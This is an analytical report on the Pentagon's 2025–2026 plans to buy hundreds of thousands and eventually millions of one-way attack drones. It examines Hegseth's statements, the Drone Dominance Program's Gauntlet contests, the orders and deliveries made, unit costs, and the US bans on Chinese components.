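# The Pentagon's plan for millions of one-way attack drones

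## What was announced, and the terms needed to follow it

A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries an explosive to its target and is destroyed in the explosion. Russia and Ukraine have used millions of drones in their war, many of them one-way attack drones. The United States was slower to buy them in bulk. For most of the past thirty years, its armed forces bought modest numbers of very capable and very expensive weapons. In 2025 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) began a programme to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones.

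On 14 October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a larger figure for the plan. He told the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army in Washington that the Pentagon would be dealing with "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year", and that the figure would go "into the millions in years to come". The association is a private body that supports the Army and runs a big arms exhibition alongside the talks. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) and *US plans millions of drones for future wars* (IANS, 2026) both printed his full sentence, in the same words.

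Hegseth spoke on a panel called "Project Agincourt: Autonomous Warfare". The panel included the civilian heads of the Air Force, Army and Navy, according to Defense News' *Pete Hegseth to discuss autonomous warfare at AUSA Annual 2026* (2026), which carries a recording. The moderator, Owen West, directs the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. He also leads Project Agincourt, the team preparing the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom). Hegseth also wants roughly an additional $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems. When he spoke, Congress had approved neither the command nor the money.

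### What the sentence leaves open

"Dealing with" 300,000 drones could mean ordering them, receiving them from the factory, or fielding them, which means giving them to units trained to fly them. The phrase is not a procurement term, and fielding can come a year or more after ordering. Reporters interpreted it differently, using words that are not in Hegseth's sentence. Oliverio's article opens with a Pentagon that wants to build its stockpile from thousands to millions, while IANS's opens with a plan to "deploy" hundreds of thousands of drones this year.

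"This year" is just as vague. It could mean calendar year 2026 or the US government's fiscal year 2027, which had begun on 1 October, two weeks before the panel. Pentagon officials use both without always saying which they mean. If "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000 and the Pentagon started with none, it would need to receive about 2,600 drones a day to reach that minimum by 31 December 2026, or about 570 a day to reach it by 30 September 2027, when the fiscal year ends. Drones already in stock would lower both figures but not change the ratio between them.

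Hegseth also didn't specify a mix of types. He said "systems", which could include explosive boats as well as aircraft. Even among aircraft, the cheapest kind costs a small fraction of what the larger kind costs, so the cost of a million would depend heavily on the mix.

### The targets of December 2025

The October statement followed an executive order on "drone dominance" that President Trump signed in June 2025 and a memorandum that Hegseth issued that July. The memorandum told the armed forces to treat certain small drones as consumables, closer to hand grenades than to aircraft. At the start of December 2025 Hegseth launched the Drone Dominance Program, which was to spend $1 billion over two years on small one-way attack drones. DIU runs the program through successive contests called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the competing drones before the Pentagon places orders.

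The Pentagon announced several targets at the launch, in slightly different words. Lopez (2025), in *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, an article from the Pentagon's news service, gives Hegseth's promises and the total number of drones the money was meant to buy. TWZ's *Pentagon Launches $1B Program To Rapidly Buy Hundreds Of Thousands Of Kamikaze* adds figures from the programme's website and its request to industry. All quantities below are promises or plans, not counts of drones delivered.

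| Date of statement | Quantity | Deadline | What the Pentagon said it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 30,000 | July 2026 | Order, and complete deliveries |
| December 2025 | Tens of thousands | In 2026 | Deliver |
| December 2025 | Over 200,000 | By 2027 | Purchase |
| December 2025 | Hundreds of thousands | By 2027 | Deliver |
| December 2025 | Over 300,000 | Early 2028 | Purchase |
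| December 2025 | About 340,000 | Over two years | Pay for manufacture |
| October 2026 | Hundreds of thousands | "This year" | "Dealing with" |
| October 2026 | Millions | "Years to come" | "Dealing with" |

"By 2027" must mean some time during 2027, not before it began, because the plan scheduled the fourth and largest phase, of 150,000 drones, between August 2027 and January 2028.

The first half of Hegseth's October sentence looks like a restatement of these targets. If "this year" meant fiscal year 2027, he was repeating a ten-month-old promise of hundreds of thousands of drones in 2027, with a vaguer verb than "deliver". If he meant calendar 2026, he was raising that year's target about tenfold with eleven weeks to go. The second reading is hard to believe because *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026) relays a Pentagon account from two weeks earlier that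 the programme had delivered "thousands" of robotic systems to the Middle East. That figure covers only one region, but it is far below hundreds of thousands. He may instead have been counting orders, which could rise quickly because placing an order takes less time than building the drones.

The December 2025 plan gave no figure above 340,000. In November 2025, Dan Driscoll, then Secretary of the Army, had said that the Army hoped to buy at least a million drones of all kinds within two to three years. Hegseth later spoke of millions of one-way attack drones across the whole Pentagon, but he gave no date, programme or exact quantity. Reaching millions depends on further purchases that the Pentagon expected to follow the first 340,000. According to Lopez's article, the early orders would give manufacturers a reason to invest, prices would fall, and the armed forces would then buy the drones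 they wanted out of their regular budgets.

The 340,000 target belongs to the Pentagon as a whole. Oliverio and IANS both attribute it to the Army, whose website republished the announcement.

### Small drones and large ones

At a March hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator said that, within the Pentagon, Drone Dominance dealt with small first-person-view drones and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) would lead on larger one-way attack drones. By October, the Pentagon had folded DAWG into a new task force inside Special Operations Command (*Hegseth Pushes Autonomy and Defense Investment at AUSA 2026*, 2026), but the division between the two types of weapon remains.

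A first-person-view (FPV) drone is usually a quadcopter, a small craft with four rotors, which a pilot steers using goggles or a screen showing the view from its camera. The pilot flies it into a vehicle, a trench or a single soldier. The senator placed these drones in Group 1, the lightest of the US military's five classes of uncrewed aircraft, with an upper limit of 20 pounds (9 kilograms). TWZ reported two likely test missions for the first Gauntlet, a strike at 10 kilometres over open country and another at 1 kilometre in a mock town, each with a dummy payload of at least 2 kilograms. The planned price was $5,000 a drone in the first phase, falling to $2,300 in the fourth. The request to industry did not specify FPV drones. TWZ inferred the type from the price, and the senator's description later supported that inference.

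The larger type is more like a slow cruise missile. The best-known example is Iran's Shahed-136, a propeller-driven drone with a triangular wing, weighing about 200 kilograms. For the basic version, the crew loads the target's coordinates before launch, and the drone flies there on its own using satellite and inertial navigation. Estimates of its range run from about 1,000 to 2,500 kilometres, and its usual warhead weighs about 40 to 50 kilograms. LUCAS, the US drone modelled on it, is smaller, has a shorter range, in the hundreds of kilometres, and reportedly costs about $35,000.

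Small FPV drones and long-range drones such as LUCAS do different jobs. A drone with a range of 10 kilometres cannot reach an airfield 500 kilometres away, and one that flies to fixed coordinates is poorly suited to hitting a moving truck. A million small drones at the lowest planned price would cost $2.3 billion, while a million at LUCAS's price would cost $35 billion, excluding launchers, storage and training. Hegseth's plan for millions of drones would therefore be fairly modest in cost if nearly all of them were FPV drones, but enormous if even a third were long-range ones.

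Officials often call both types *attritable*, meaning cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. One-way drones never come back, so for them the word means that a commander can afford to fire many, knowing that some will miss or crash and that the enemy will jam or shoot down others.

### How the Pentagon buys weapons

A weapon goes through several steps between being announced and being ready to use, and officials quote numbers from every step. The first step is usually a *requirement*, a statement by one of the armed services of what it needs a weapon to do. The Pentagon then includes the cost in its *budget request*, which the president sends to Congress for the fiscal year starting the following October. A figure in the request is only what the administration would like to spend.

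Congress acts on the request through two kinds of law. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy and *authorises* programmes, while an *appropriation* supplies the money. Congress usually fails to pass the yearly appropriation by 1 October and instead passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps spending near the previous year's level and generally forbids new programmes and increases in production. That rule is a problem for a plan built around a steep increase in production. At the same October meeting, General Clark, who commands US Army Pacific, called working under a continuing resolution his command's "biggest challenge" and said the Army had more experience with stopgaps than with proper appropriations.

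Congress can also provide money through a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that passes the Senate by simple majority. The first $1 billion for Drone Dominance came from such a law in 2025, and Hegseth hoped to get his extra $50 billion the same way. The small drones promised in December 2025 therefore had funding from the start, but as of mid-October 2026 Congress had not approved any money for the plan for millions of drones.

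Once the Pentagon has the money, it signs a *contract* and places an order. The manufacturer then makes a *delivery*. Government inspectors check the drones against the contract, and if the drones pass, the government takes ownership, which is called *acceptance*. A unit still needs batteries, warheads, radios, spare parts and trained pilots before it can fight with an accepted drone.

Drone Dominance keeps these last steps but shifts more of the financial risk to the makers. On a large conventional programme, the Pentagon commonly pays the contractor as work proceeds, and on some contracts it reimburses costs. Under Drone Dominance, TWZ reported, it pays a fixed price only for drones "delivered, inspected and accepted", and makers bear the cost of development and of setting up production. The Pentagon places the orders under a legal power meant for prototypes, which lets it skip many normal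 contracting rules. The arrangement protects the taxpayer from paying for drones that never arrive or do not work, but it does nothing to make them arrive on time. Without advance payments, a small company may struggle to finance a production line for tens of thousands of drones.

In a speech at the National War College, Hegseth also pledged to speed up the rest of the acquisition system by overhauling how the Pentagon defines requirements, manages purchases and tests new systems. He used the word "speed" more than 25 times in an hour, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth*.

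US law separates the people who prepare forces from the people who command them in war. The *services* (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) recruit, train and equip. The US also has eleven *combatant commands*, joint headquarters that each direct forces from several services in a region or for a particular function. The Army, for example, would buy drones and train a company to fly them, and Indo-Pacific Command would decide where that company fought. Special Operations Command is the best-known exception, a combatant command with its own budget and buying powers. Hegseth wants AutoWarCom to be another. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes his phrase "service-like authorities", which means the powers to buy equipment, train and organise. The Pentagon has to ask Congress for legislation, and its target date for the command is 1 October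 2027, the day after fiscal year 2027 ends. If Hegseth meant that fiscal year, his hundreds of thousands of drones would be due before the command existed. Cancian (2026), in *Reshaping Defense*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged that all of Hegseth's autumn initiatives face a long process.

### The aim of replacing costly weapons

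Accounts of the plan often describe it as a switch from expensive conventional weapons to cheap ones that run on AI, and much of that description comes from journalists. Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), written after Hegseth announced the command on 30 September, said the move reflected a push to shift from costly conventional platforms to cheaper, "AI-driven" systems. It also said that such systems had proved decisive in recent conflicts and that people in the Pentagon increasingly saw reliance on the most expensive weapons as unsustainable. These are Reuters' own judgements, and the article quotes no official for them.

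Hegseth's quoted words are narrower. In the September speech he said that cheap computing, "superintelligence" and commercial manufacturing had spread "low-cost, high-precision strike", which is now available to everyone, enemies included. As Vincent reported, he also said that Ukraine showed the need for a system built to adapt, and that its lesson "is not that one type of drone wins wars". In October, by Oliverio's paraphrase, he said that traditional defence firms remained important but that the Pentagon also needed lower-cost systems that could be made at scale. This is an argument for adding cheap weapons to the existing force. He may well want more, but in these remarks he doesn't name any ship, aircraft or missile that the drones would replace.

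At the December 2025 launch, Hegseth said, "We cannot afford to shoot down cheap drones with $2 million missiles." Buying attack drones does not solve this defensive problem, because US forces would still have to stop the attacker's drones, and for that the Pentagon needs cheaper interceptors, guns or jammers. Hegseth also said that US forces must field attack drones in large quantities, which is a separate point with its own justification.

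One $2 million missile costs as much as 57 drones at LUCAS's reported price, or about 870 small ones at the lowest price planned for Drone Dominance. Purchase prices alone are little use for comparing the weapons, though. A fair comparison needs the *cost per kill*, which is the average amount spent for each target destroyed, counting the weapons that miss or fail. It also needs targets that both weapons can reach and destroy. A 2-kilogram charge can wreck a truck but will do almost nothing to a concrete bunker.

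A low price doesn't imply much AI either. Military operators were to fly the first small drones in a competition, and an ordinary FPV drone depends on its pilot until it hits. Some makers add software that keeps the drone locked on its target after the radio link fails, and the larger drones can fly for hours with no one steering. But Hegseth's sentence in October set no minimum level of autonomy, and the Pentagon could reach every number in it with drones that people fly by hand.

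## The Drone Dominance Program: contests, orders and deliveries

Small FPV drones have a fuller public record than any other part of Hegseth's plan. DIU publishes the contest rankings and a running count of orders and deliveries, so anyone can compare Hegseth's numbers with DIU's.

The programme grew out of Executive Order 14307, Trump's June 2025 order on drones, and the memorandum Hegseth issued a month later to carry it out. In *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, West and Metz (2026) told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the memorandum aimed to build up American drone makers, give troops a variety of cheap drones and make drones part of combat training. Travis Metz manages the programme, and West was then the Pentagon's senior adviser on it.

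The memorandum also set a deadline of 30 September 2026, the end of fiscal year 2026, for every squad, an infantry unit of roughly a dozen soldiers, to have small one-way attack drones, according to Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026). In mid-2025 the Pentagon had no supplier that could build drones in such numbers and no programme to buy them, and it used Drone Dominance to try to create both.

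### How the four contests work

Each phase begins with a Gauntlet and ends when the winners have delivered their drones. The Pentagon publishes a request describing the missions and picks entrants from the companies that reply. Military operators then fly the entries, and programme staff score the results. The higher a company ranks, the more drones the Pentagon orders from it. The next Gauntlet begins about six months later, with harder missions and more countermeasures.

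The Pentagon expected the price per drone to fall from $5,000 to $2,300 because fewer factories would fill bigger orders. In the original plan, as Lopez described it, 12 companies would share $150 million for the first 30,000 drones, and five would share $345 million for the last 150,000. West and Metz later said the last phase would have three to five winners.

A company that loses one round can enter the next. On the programme's website, the Department of War stressed that the programme was not a "down select", the usual process in which the Pentagon narrows a field of designs until one is left. Holding a new contest every six months suits FPV drones, whose radios and software can go out of date within months. But a company that has paid for its own production line can lose its place in the next round while it is still filling orders from the last.

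### Gauntlet 1 at Fort Benning

The first contest ran from 18 February to early March 2026 at Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia. The Pentagon invited 25 companies, mostly small or mid-sized. About 100 military operators flew the drones after two hours' training on each, according to IDGA's *Drone Dominance Program Explained*, a guide from a defence conference organiser.

The missions closely followed those DIU had suggested to industry. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* describes a strike on a fixed target in the open, up to 6.6 miles (10.6 kilometres) away, and another in a congested urban area at up to 1.2 miles (1.9 kilometres). Programme staff scored each entrant out of 100, based on the results, the operators' ratings and an estimate of how many drones the company could produce. Most companies also joined an optional test with live warheads, but their own pilots flew the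 drones.

Skycutter, a London company, won with 99.3 points. Neros, a Californian start-up founded by drone racers, came second with 87.5, and Napatree Technology third with 80.3. Eleven companies qualified for orders, and the last six scored between 70 and 73.

The operators ranked Skycutter's drone third, behind Napatree's and Neros's, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program*. But Skycutter came first in the long-distance strike and second in the urban one, and the judges rated its production capacity as strong. It had developed the drone with SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer. In Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026), Skycutter's co-founder said that SkyFall made 123,000 units a month.

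Its entry, the Shrike 10 Fiber, trails up to 12.4 miles (20 kilometres) of fibre-optic cable. The pilot's commands and the camera's picture travel along the cable, so a jammer has no radio link to disrupt. The cable adds weight and cost but keeps the picture clear until impact. Inside Unmanned Systems suggested that this impressed American evaluators who had seen few such drones.

Officials warned on the programme's website that the ranking was "not a statement about the best drones in the industry". The contest measured how well existing products suited a few set missions. A fixed-wing aircraft and a quadcopter behave differently inside a building, and a capable drone could score badly if soldiers found it hard to learn in two hours. DIU later disclosed that only 24% of the drones had reached 10 kilometres on the long-distance mission.

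### Gauntlet 2 at Fort Carson

The Pentagon added a qualifying round to the second contest. In June, 49 companies brought 79 designs to Camp Grayling in Michigan, and 19 of the companies went on to Fort Carson, Colorado, in August. Each entrant in the qualifying round brought 20 drones, while the finalists had to bring 120, according to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. The larger number made it harder to win with a few carefully built prototypes.

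The missions were also to be harder. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' preview, *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials*, operators would have four days to learn each drone before flying it by day and night, under continuous jamming and against moving targets. The scoring would also favour software that reduces the pilot's work, such as automatic target recognition and terminal guidance, which steers the drone through the last part of its flight.

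The entrants competed in two missions, "deep strike" over long distances and "close quarters battle" in and around buildings. Harper (2026) reported the results in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. Perennial Autonomy won the deep-strike mission, ahead of Hyperscale, Neros, Skycutter and Swarm Defense Technologies. Neros won at close quarters, followed by ORQA US, XTEND Reality, Vector and ModalAI. Swarm, XTEND and Vector had all missed out on orders in Gauntlet 1, so losing companies were able to come back, as promised.

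DIU said that operators had made 1,858 flights with 23 platforms from the 19 companies. Eleven entries competed in deep strike and 12 at close quarters, but Neros said it used the same drone for both, so the Pentagon tested slightly fewer than 23 different designs.

All 11 platforms in Gauntlet 2's deep-strike mission reached 15 kilometres. DIU compared this with the 24% that had reached 10 kilometres in Gauntlet 1. There was clearly progress, but the comparison exaggerates it. In Gauntlet 1 every company flew the long mission, including those whose drones were better suited to streets and buildings, while the deep-strike entrants in Gauntlet 2 had passed a qualifying round and could specialise in distance. The two figures may also count different things. "Each platform made it to 15 kilometres" could be true of a design that got there once and failed on its other flights. The 24% could be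 a share of flights or of entrants, and may well be the latter, since six entrants out of 25 is exactly 24%.

### Jamming, weather and combat

The entries flew 1,858 sorties, an average of about 81 each, which is enough to distinguish a drone that hits its target half the time from one that hits three times in four. But DIU's announcement, which gave a distance and a ranking, omitted the hit rates a buyer needs to work out the cost per kill. If a drone flies 15 kilometres but hits one time in five, each hit costs five times the drone's purchase price. The cost per kill is higher still if some hits do too little damage.

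Jamming on an American test range is more limited and predictable than jamming at the front. The range has to protect civil aircraft and phone networks from interference, which limits how strongly and on which frequencies it can jam, and its staff plan the jamming in advance. In Ukraine, both sides change frequencies and equipment as soon as the other adapts, so a drone that got through in August may fail in October. A Gauntlet can show at most that a design withstands one known set of countermeasures. That is a useful minimum, and better than Gauntlet 1, which had no continuous jamming.

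The two contests also tested drones only in the weather of late winter in Georgia and August in Colorado. Fort Carson is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where thin air gives rotors less lift, so reaching 15 kilometres there is a respectable result. The August flights did not test the drones in snow, with icing propellers or with reduced battery capacity in the cold, all of which matter in Korea, the Arctic or a Ukrainian winter.

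Combat adds problems that no test range can safely reproduce. Pilots are tired and under fire, and the enemy hunts them with drones. They first have to find a target, which may be a decoy or sit under netting that stops the drone short. The contest also used samples from companies competing for a contract, whereas the Pentagon will be using drones made by the thousands and stored for months. Inspectors can catch some manufacturing faults, but the Pentagon will learn how often the drones fail only by using them in the field.

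### Orders against deliveries

In March 2026 the Pentagon announced that the Gauntlet 1 winners would receive orders for 30,000 drones. Metz said in June, "We have ordered 30,000, which are being delivered now." But at about the same time, Breaking Defense reported, the programme's tracker showed orders for 20,000, from ten of the 11 winners. Napatree, which finished third, did not yet have a contract.

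By 25 August the tracker showed 22,320 drones ordered and 13,440 delivered (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). Perennial Autonomy had by then replaced Napatree on the list. The increase of 2,320 in orders is probably Perennial's, because it is exactly halfway between the second-placed company's 2,400 and the fourth-placed company's 2,240. If so, the total leaves out a bonus order of 2,000 that the Pentagon gave Neros in August for finishing early, and the true figure was 24,320. The Pentagon had announced 30,000 drones and may have held back the rest for more such bonuses.

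| Date in 2026 | Ordered | Shipped or delivered | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | 20,000 | 2,960 | 1,040 |
| 25 August | 22,320 | 13,440 | No total published |

The contracts required half the drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. For orders placed in March, those deadlines fell around the end of May and the end of July. By early June the companies had shipped 15% of the drones. By 25 August, about a month after the final deadline, they had delivered 60%, and only Neros, Griffon Aerospace and Ukrainian Defense Drones (UDD) had completed their orders. Roblin blames a shortage of parts that comply with the Pentagon's ban on Chinese components.

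Deliveries sped up considerably over the summer, averaging about 130 drones a day between the two counts. That is less than a quarter of the 570 a day needed to meet Hegseth's pledge starting from zero, even under the interpretation that allows a slower pace.

Acceptance took even longer. Neros had shipped its whole order by early June, but Roblin dates the completed delivery to early July. In late August every drone delivered by Skycutter, UDD and ModalAI was still marked as awaiting inspection. Inspectors may have found problems with the parts, or the paperwork may have been slow. The Pentagon pays only for drones it has accepted, so at the planned price of $5,000 each, UDD would have been waiting for about $10 million for the 2,000 drones it had already built.

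The tracker lists drones by manufacturer, so it does not show how many squads had received any by Hegseth's 30 September deadline. Even squads with drones may not have been ready to use them as weapons, because the Pentagon was seeking warheads separately. In the spring it chose five companies as potential warhead suppliers.

The latest published delivery count is still the one from 25 August, but the Pentagon has ordered more drones since then. After Gauntlet 2, it planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the nine winners. Terrill (2026) reported on 1 October in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* that the Pentagon had ordered 14,000 from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial, which leaves about 38,000 for the other seven companies.

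The new orders depended more on performance at Fort Carson than on a record of delivering. Griffon and UDD, two of the three companies to finish their first orders by late August, both entered Gauntlet 2 and won no orders. Perennial had not delivered any drones from its Gauntlet 1 order by then, although it had taken over that order late and had supplied other drones directly to American units. Buying whichever drone performs best makes sense for the soldiers. But Griffon and UDD may now have idle production lines, and investors will notice that delivering in full did not earn either company a second order. The Pentagon wants private investors to pay for the programme's factories, so this could make later rounds harder to finance.

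### What each drone costs

In June 2026 the Pentagon raised its target for the lowest price from $2,300 to about $3,000 a drone, without saying why. The increase would add $105 million to the cost of the 150,000 drones planned for the last phase. Two likely reasons are the rules against foreign parts and the extra software that later contests reward.

Officials described the Gauntlet 2 drones as "cheaper" than those from Gauntlet 1 but published no unit prices. The only large order with a public value does not show that prices fell. Terrill put Neros's winnings from the contests at roughly $100 million. Neros has won orders for 18,400 drones in the programme, including the bonus, which works out at about $5,400 each. If the $100 million covers only the 14,000 from Gauntlet 2, the price is over $7,000. Both figures are rough because the orders may include controllers, spare batteries and other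 equipment. The Marine Corps separately bought about 8,000 Neros drones for $17 million, or $2,125 each, which is already below the original target for 2027. The Gauntlet 2 model has guidance software that can fly it to a target the operator has selected, which may explain part of the price difference.

Neros can sell a basic FPV drone for about $2,000. Nothing published so far shows that the programme can buy more capable ones, with American parts and resistance to jamming, for $3,000. In Ukraine, versions of Skycutter's Shrike cost from about $300 to $1,500.

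### Gauntlet 2.5, the "bomber" contest

In July 2026 the Pentagon added a contest for small drones that drop bombs and fly home. The bomber should carry at least 8 kilograms over a mission range of 15 to 30 kilometres and strike several targets in one flight, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon adds ‘bombers’ to Drone Dominance Program* (2026). The Pentagon expected most entries to weigh no more than 55 pounds (25 kilograms) without their payload, light enough for soldiers or a small vehicle to carry. Entries would also have to work in all weather and resist jamming.

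The Pentagon planned to buy up to 1,200 bomber drones for about $32 million, or nearly $27,000 each with their support equipment. That is five times the price of a Gauntlet 1 drone, but a bomber that survives six or more missions could cost less per attack, depending on the price of its bombs. The makers would have two and a half months to deliver the first half, as with the one-way drones, and five months to complete the order.

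Officials scheduled the contest for October 2026, but no results had been published as of early December. The contest will not help fulfill Hegseth's pledge, because it is for drones that return rather than one-way attack drones.

### Why the totals differ

Sources give at least three figures for the final size of Drone Dominance. In February 2026, Flying's *25 Manufacturers to Compete in Pentagon’s $150M Drone Dominance ‘Gauntlet’* said the Pentagon would deliver about 340,000 drones by the end of the programme in 2027. Chomsky, in *U.S. Department of War selects 25 vendors to accelerate drone fielding*, gave about 300,000 by 2027. Also in February 2026, West and Metz told the Senate they meant to buy "over 200,000" by January 2028.

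The 340,000 figure looks like the sum of the four planned phases. The first was for 30,000 drones and the fourth for 150,000, which leaves 100,000 for the third if the second was always meant to be 60,000. If the price per drone fell in equal steps from $5,000 to $2,300, all four phases would cost about $1.06 billion, close to the programme's $1.1 billion budget. The 300,000 figure is a rounder version of the same total. Lopez's article used both, "some 300,000" for the number of drones the Pentagon was asking industry about and 340,000 for the number the money would buy.

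"Over 200,000" is a more cautious promise about the same programme. It was already in use in December 2025, so it is not a cut from 340,000. It could still be met if a phase shrank or prices stayed high. Prices seem to be the weak point. The 340,000 drones would cost about $1.23 billion, more than the programme's budget, if prices fell in equal steps to $3,000 instead of $2,300. At $5,400 each, the rough average for Neros's orders, the whole budget would buy about 204,000.

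In July 2026, Metz told Reuters that the programme would have ordered just under 200,000 drones in total by February (*Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output*, 2026). He was most likely counting the first three phases, which would total 190,000. The February date has probably slipped, because Terrill later reported that Gauntlet 3 would begin in spring 2027 and that the whole competition would end that autumn.

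### The orders set against the pledge

When Hegseth spoke on 14 October, the Pentagon had ordered 22,320 drones after Gauntlet 1 according to its own tracker, or 30,000 according to its officials. The 60,000 planned from Gauntlet 2 would bring the total to between 82,000 and 90,000, less than half the minimum of 200,000 that the pledge implies.

The shortfall depends on what Hegseth meant by "this year" and "dealing with". The table below gives running totals for the programme, assuming that the Pentagon buys 100,000 drones after Gauntlet 3 in spring 2027 and that makers get the same deadlines as after Gauntlet 1 and meet them.

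| | By 31 December 2026 | By 30 September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 82,000 to 90,000 | 182,000 to 190,000 |
| Still to order for 200,000 | 110,000 to 118,000 | 10,000 to 18,000 |
| Delivered | 52,000 to 60,000 | 132,000 to 190,000 |
| Still to deliver for 200,000 | 140,000 to 148,000 | 10,000 to 68,000 |

If Hegseth meant orders in calendar year 2026, the Pentagon would have to order at least another 110,000 drones in the eleven weeks after his speech. At $3,000 to $5,000 each, they would cost between $330 million and $590 million. The programme's budget could perhaps cover that, but only if the Pentagon spent the money for later phases before holding their contests, which would defeat the contests' purpose.

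New orders would hardly increase deliveries in calendar year 2026, because makers would have no time to build the drones. Even if every maker met its deadline, the Pentagon would have at most 60,000 drones by the end of December. At last summer's pace of 130 a day, it would have about 30,000.

Fiscal year 2027 fits the pledge much better. A Gauntlet 3 purchase on the planned scale would bring total orders to just under 200,000. The Pentagon could cover the rest with a fairly modest extra order, either by enlarging that purchase or by holding Gauntlet 4 early enough to place some orders before 30 September 2027. This reading counts orders from the start of the programme, including fiscal year 2026 orders from Gauntlet 1 and any placed in September 2026 after Gauntlet 2. If Hegseth meant only drones ordered within fiscal year 2027, Gauntlet 3 would supply about 100,000 and the Pentagon would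 need roughly as many again.

Makers could in theory complete deliveries by September 2027, but they would have to deliver much faster. If they kept delivering 130 a day, the total would reach only about 66,000 by then. They will probably speed up, since the new orders are larger and some companies are building bigger factories. Neros, which was making 2,500 drones a month at its old headquarters, says its new plant in Torrance, California, should produce 100,000 by the end of 2026. Metz also argued that going from zero to 200,000 is much harder than expanding afterwards. That may be right, but Hegseth promised the first 200,000 for "this year".

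Purchases outside Drone Dominance could narrow the gap. The Marine Corps' 8,000 Neros drones count towards any total for the whole Pentagon, and the Army has also bought FPV drones. Larger drones add little so far. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 "autonomous and counter-drone" systems to US forces in the Middle East that year (Seapower Magazine, *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR*, 2026). Just over 1,300 of them were one-way attack drones (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*, 2026), and more than 24,000 were systems for defending against drones. Adding all 25,000 to the planned small-drone orders would still give no more than 115,000.

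The programme is far too small to supply the "millions in years to come". If all four phases go to plan, they will supply 340,000 drones, leaving the Pentagon 660,000 short of its first million. At $3,000 each, the extra drones would cost about $2 billion, nearly twice the programme's whole budget.

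## Building drones without Chinese parts

The Pentagon could probably find the money for its first million small drones more easily than the parts. Ukraine and Russia build drones by the million largely from cheap Chinese parts, but US law and the programme's own rules bar American makers from using many of them. A shortage of permitted components probably delayed the Gauntlet 1 deliveries, as Roblin suggested.

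### What the law bars

Congress has gradually added restrictions to the annual NDAA since the fiscal year 2019 act. The table is based on Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain*.

| Provision | Effect |
|---|---|
| Section 889, fiscal 2019 | Bars components from five Chinese companies, including Huawei and Hikvision |
| Section 848, fiscal 2020 | Bars the Pentagon from buying or operating drones made in "covered" countries or by companies based there |
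| Section 5949, fiscal 2023 | From 23 December 2027, restricts purchases of electronics with chips from certain Chinese makers |
| American Security Drone Act, fiscal 2024 | Widens the group of barred sellers |
| Section 805, fiscal 2024 | Since 30 June 2026, bars contracts with companies on a list of Chinese military companies, including the battery maker CATL |
| Section 154, fiscal 2024 | From 1 October 2027, bars purchases of CATL batteries |

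The covered countries are mainly China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. West told senators in March that the restrictions also bar about seven critical components from these countries, but that many smaller parts still came from China, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026).

One reason for the bans is spying. The Commerce Secretary found that the built-in software of some foreign drones can send data back to the manufacturer in ways operators cannot control, according to the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026). The other reason is that China could cut off supplies. In 2023 it restricted exports of germanium, which is used in thermal-camera lenses, and it later restricted exports of rare earths and graphite, according to the venture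 investor Oleksandr Kopyl in LB.ua's *Tougher than the NDAA* (2026). *Small Unmanned Aerial Systems Production by the Millions*, a Naval Postgraduate School study by the Marines Gonzalez, Rhodes and Bert (2025), reports that blacklisting had already cut leading American drone makers off from batteries and forced them to search urgently for other suppliers.

According to Kopyl, the NDAA does not prohibit Chinese motors in Group 1 drones. Congress may have allowed them because a bare motor holds no data, so the only worry is about supply.

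### The stricter rules of August 2026

Drone Dominance closed that gap for the drones it buys. In April 2026 the Pentagon published a schedule of sourcing rules for 13 types of component, which get stricter with each phase. These are the minimum requirements for the parts that matter most:

| Start | Motors | Batteries | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Assembly outside covered countries; certain metals only from approved countries | Pack assembly outside covered countries; nothing from CATL or other listed companies | Flight-controller assembly outside covered countries |
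| February 2027 | Winding and magnet production outside covered countries; disclosure of where the rare earths came from | Cells from outside covered countries | Satellite-navigation receivers from outside covered countries |
| August 2027 | No further change | No further change | Flight-controller software under the control of a US entity and open to audit |

In March, Metz told senators that the second phase would allow no Chinese batteries or motors. The April schedule was looser. Until February 2027, a battery pack assembled in Taiwan could contain Chinese cells if they came from an unlisted company, and a motor assembled in Ohio could contain Chinese magnets. On 23 July the Pentagon revised the framework. Reuters described the revised version as a requirement for American parts and said it made a big surge in production much harder. In March, West had stated a milder aim, that the drones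 would be "American or allied" by late 2027.

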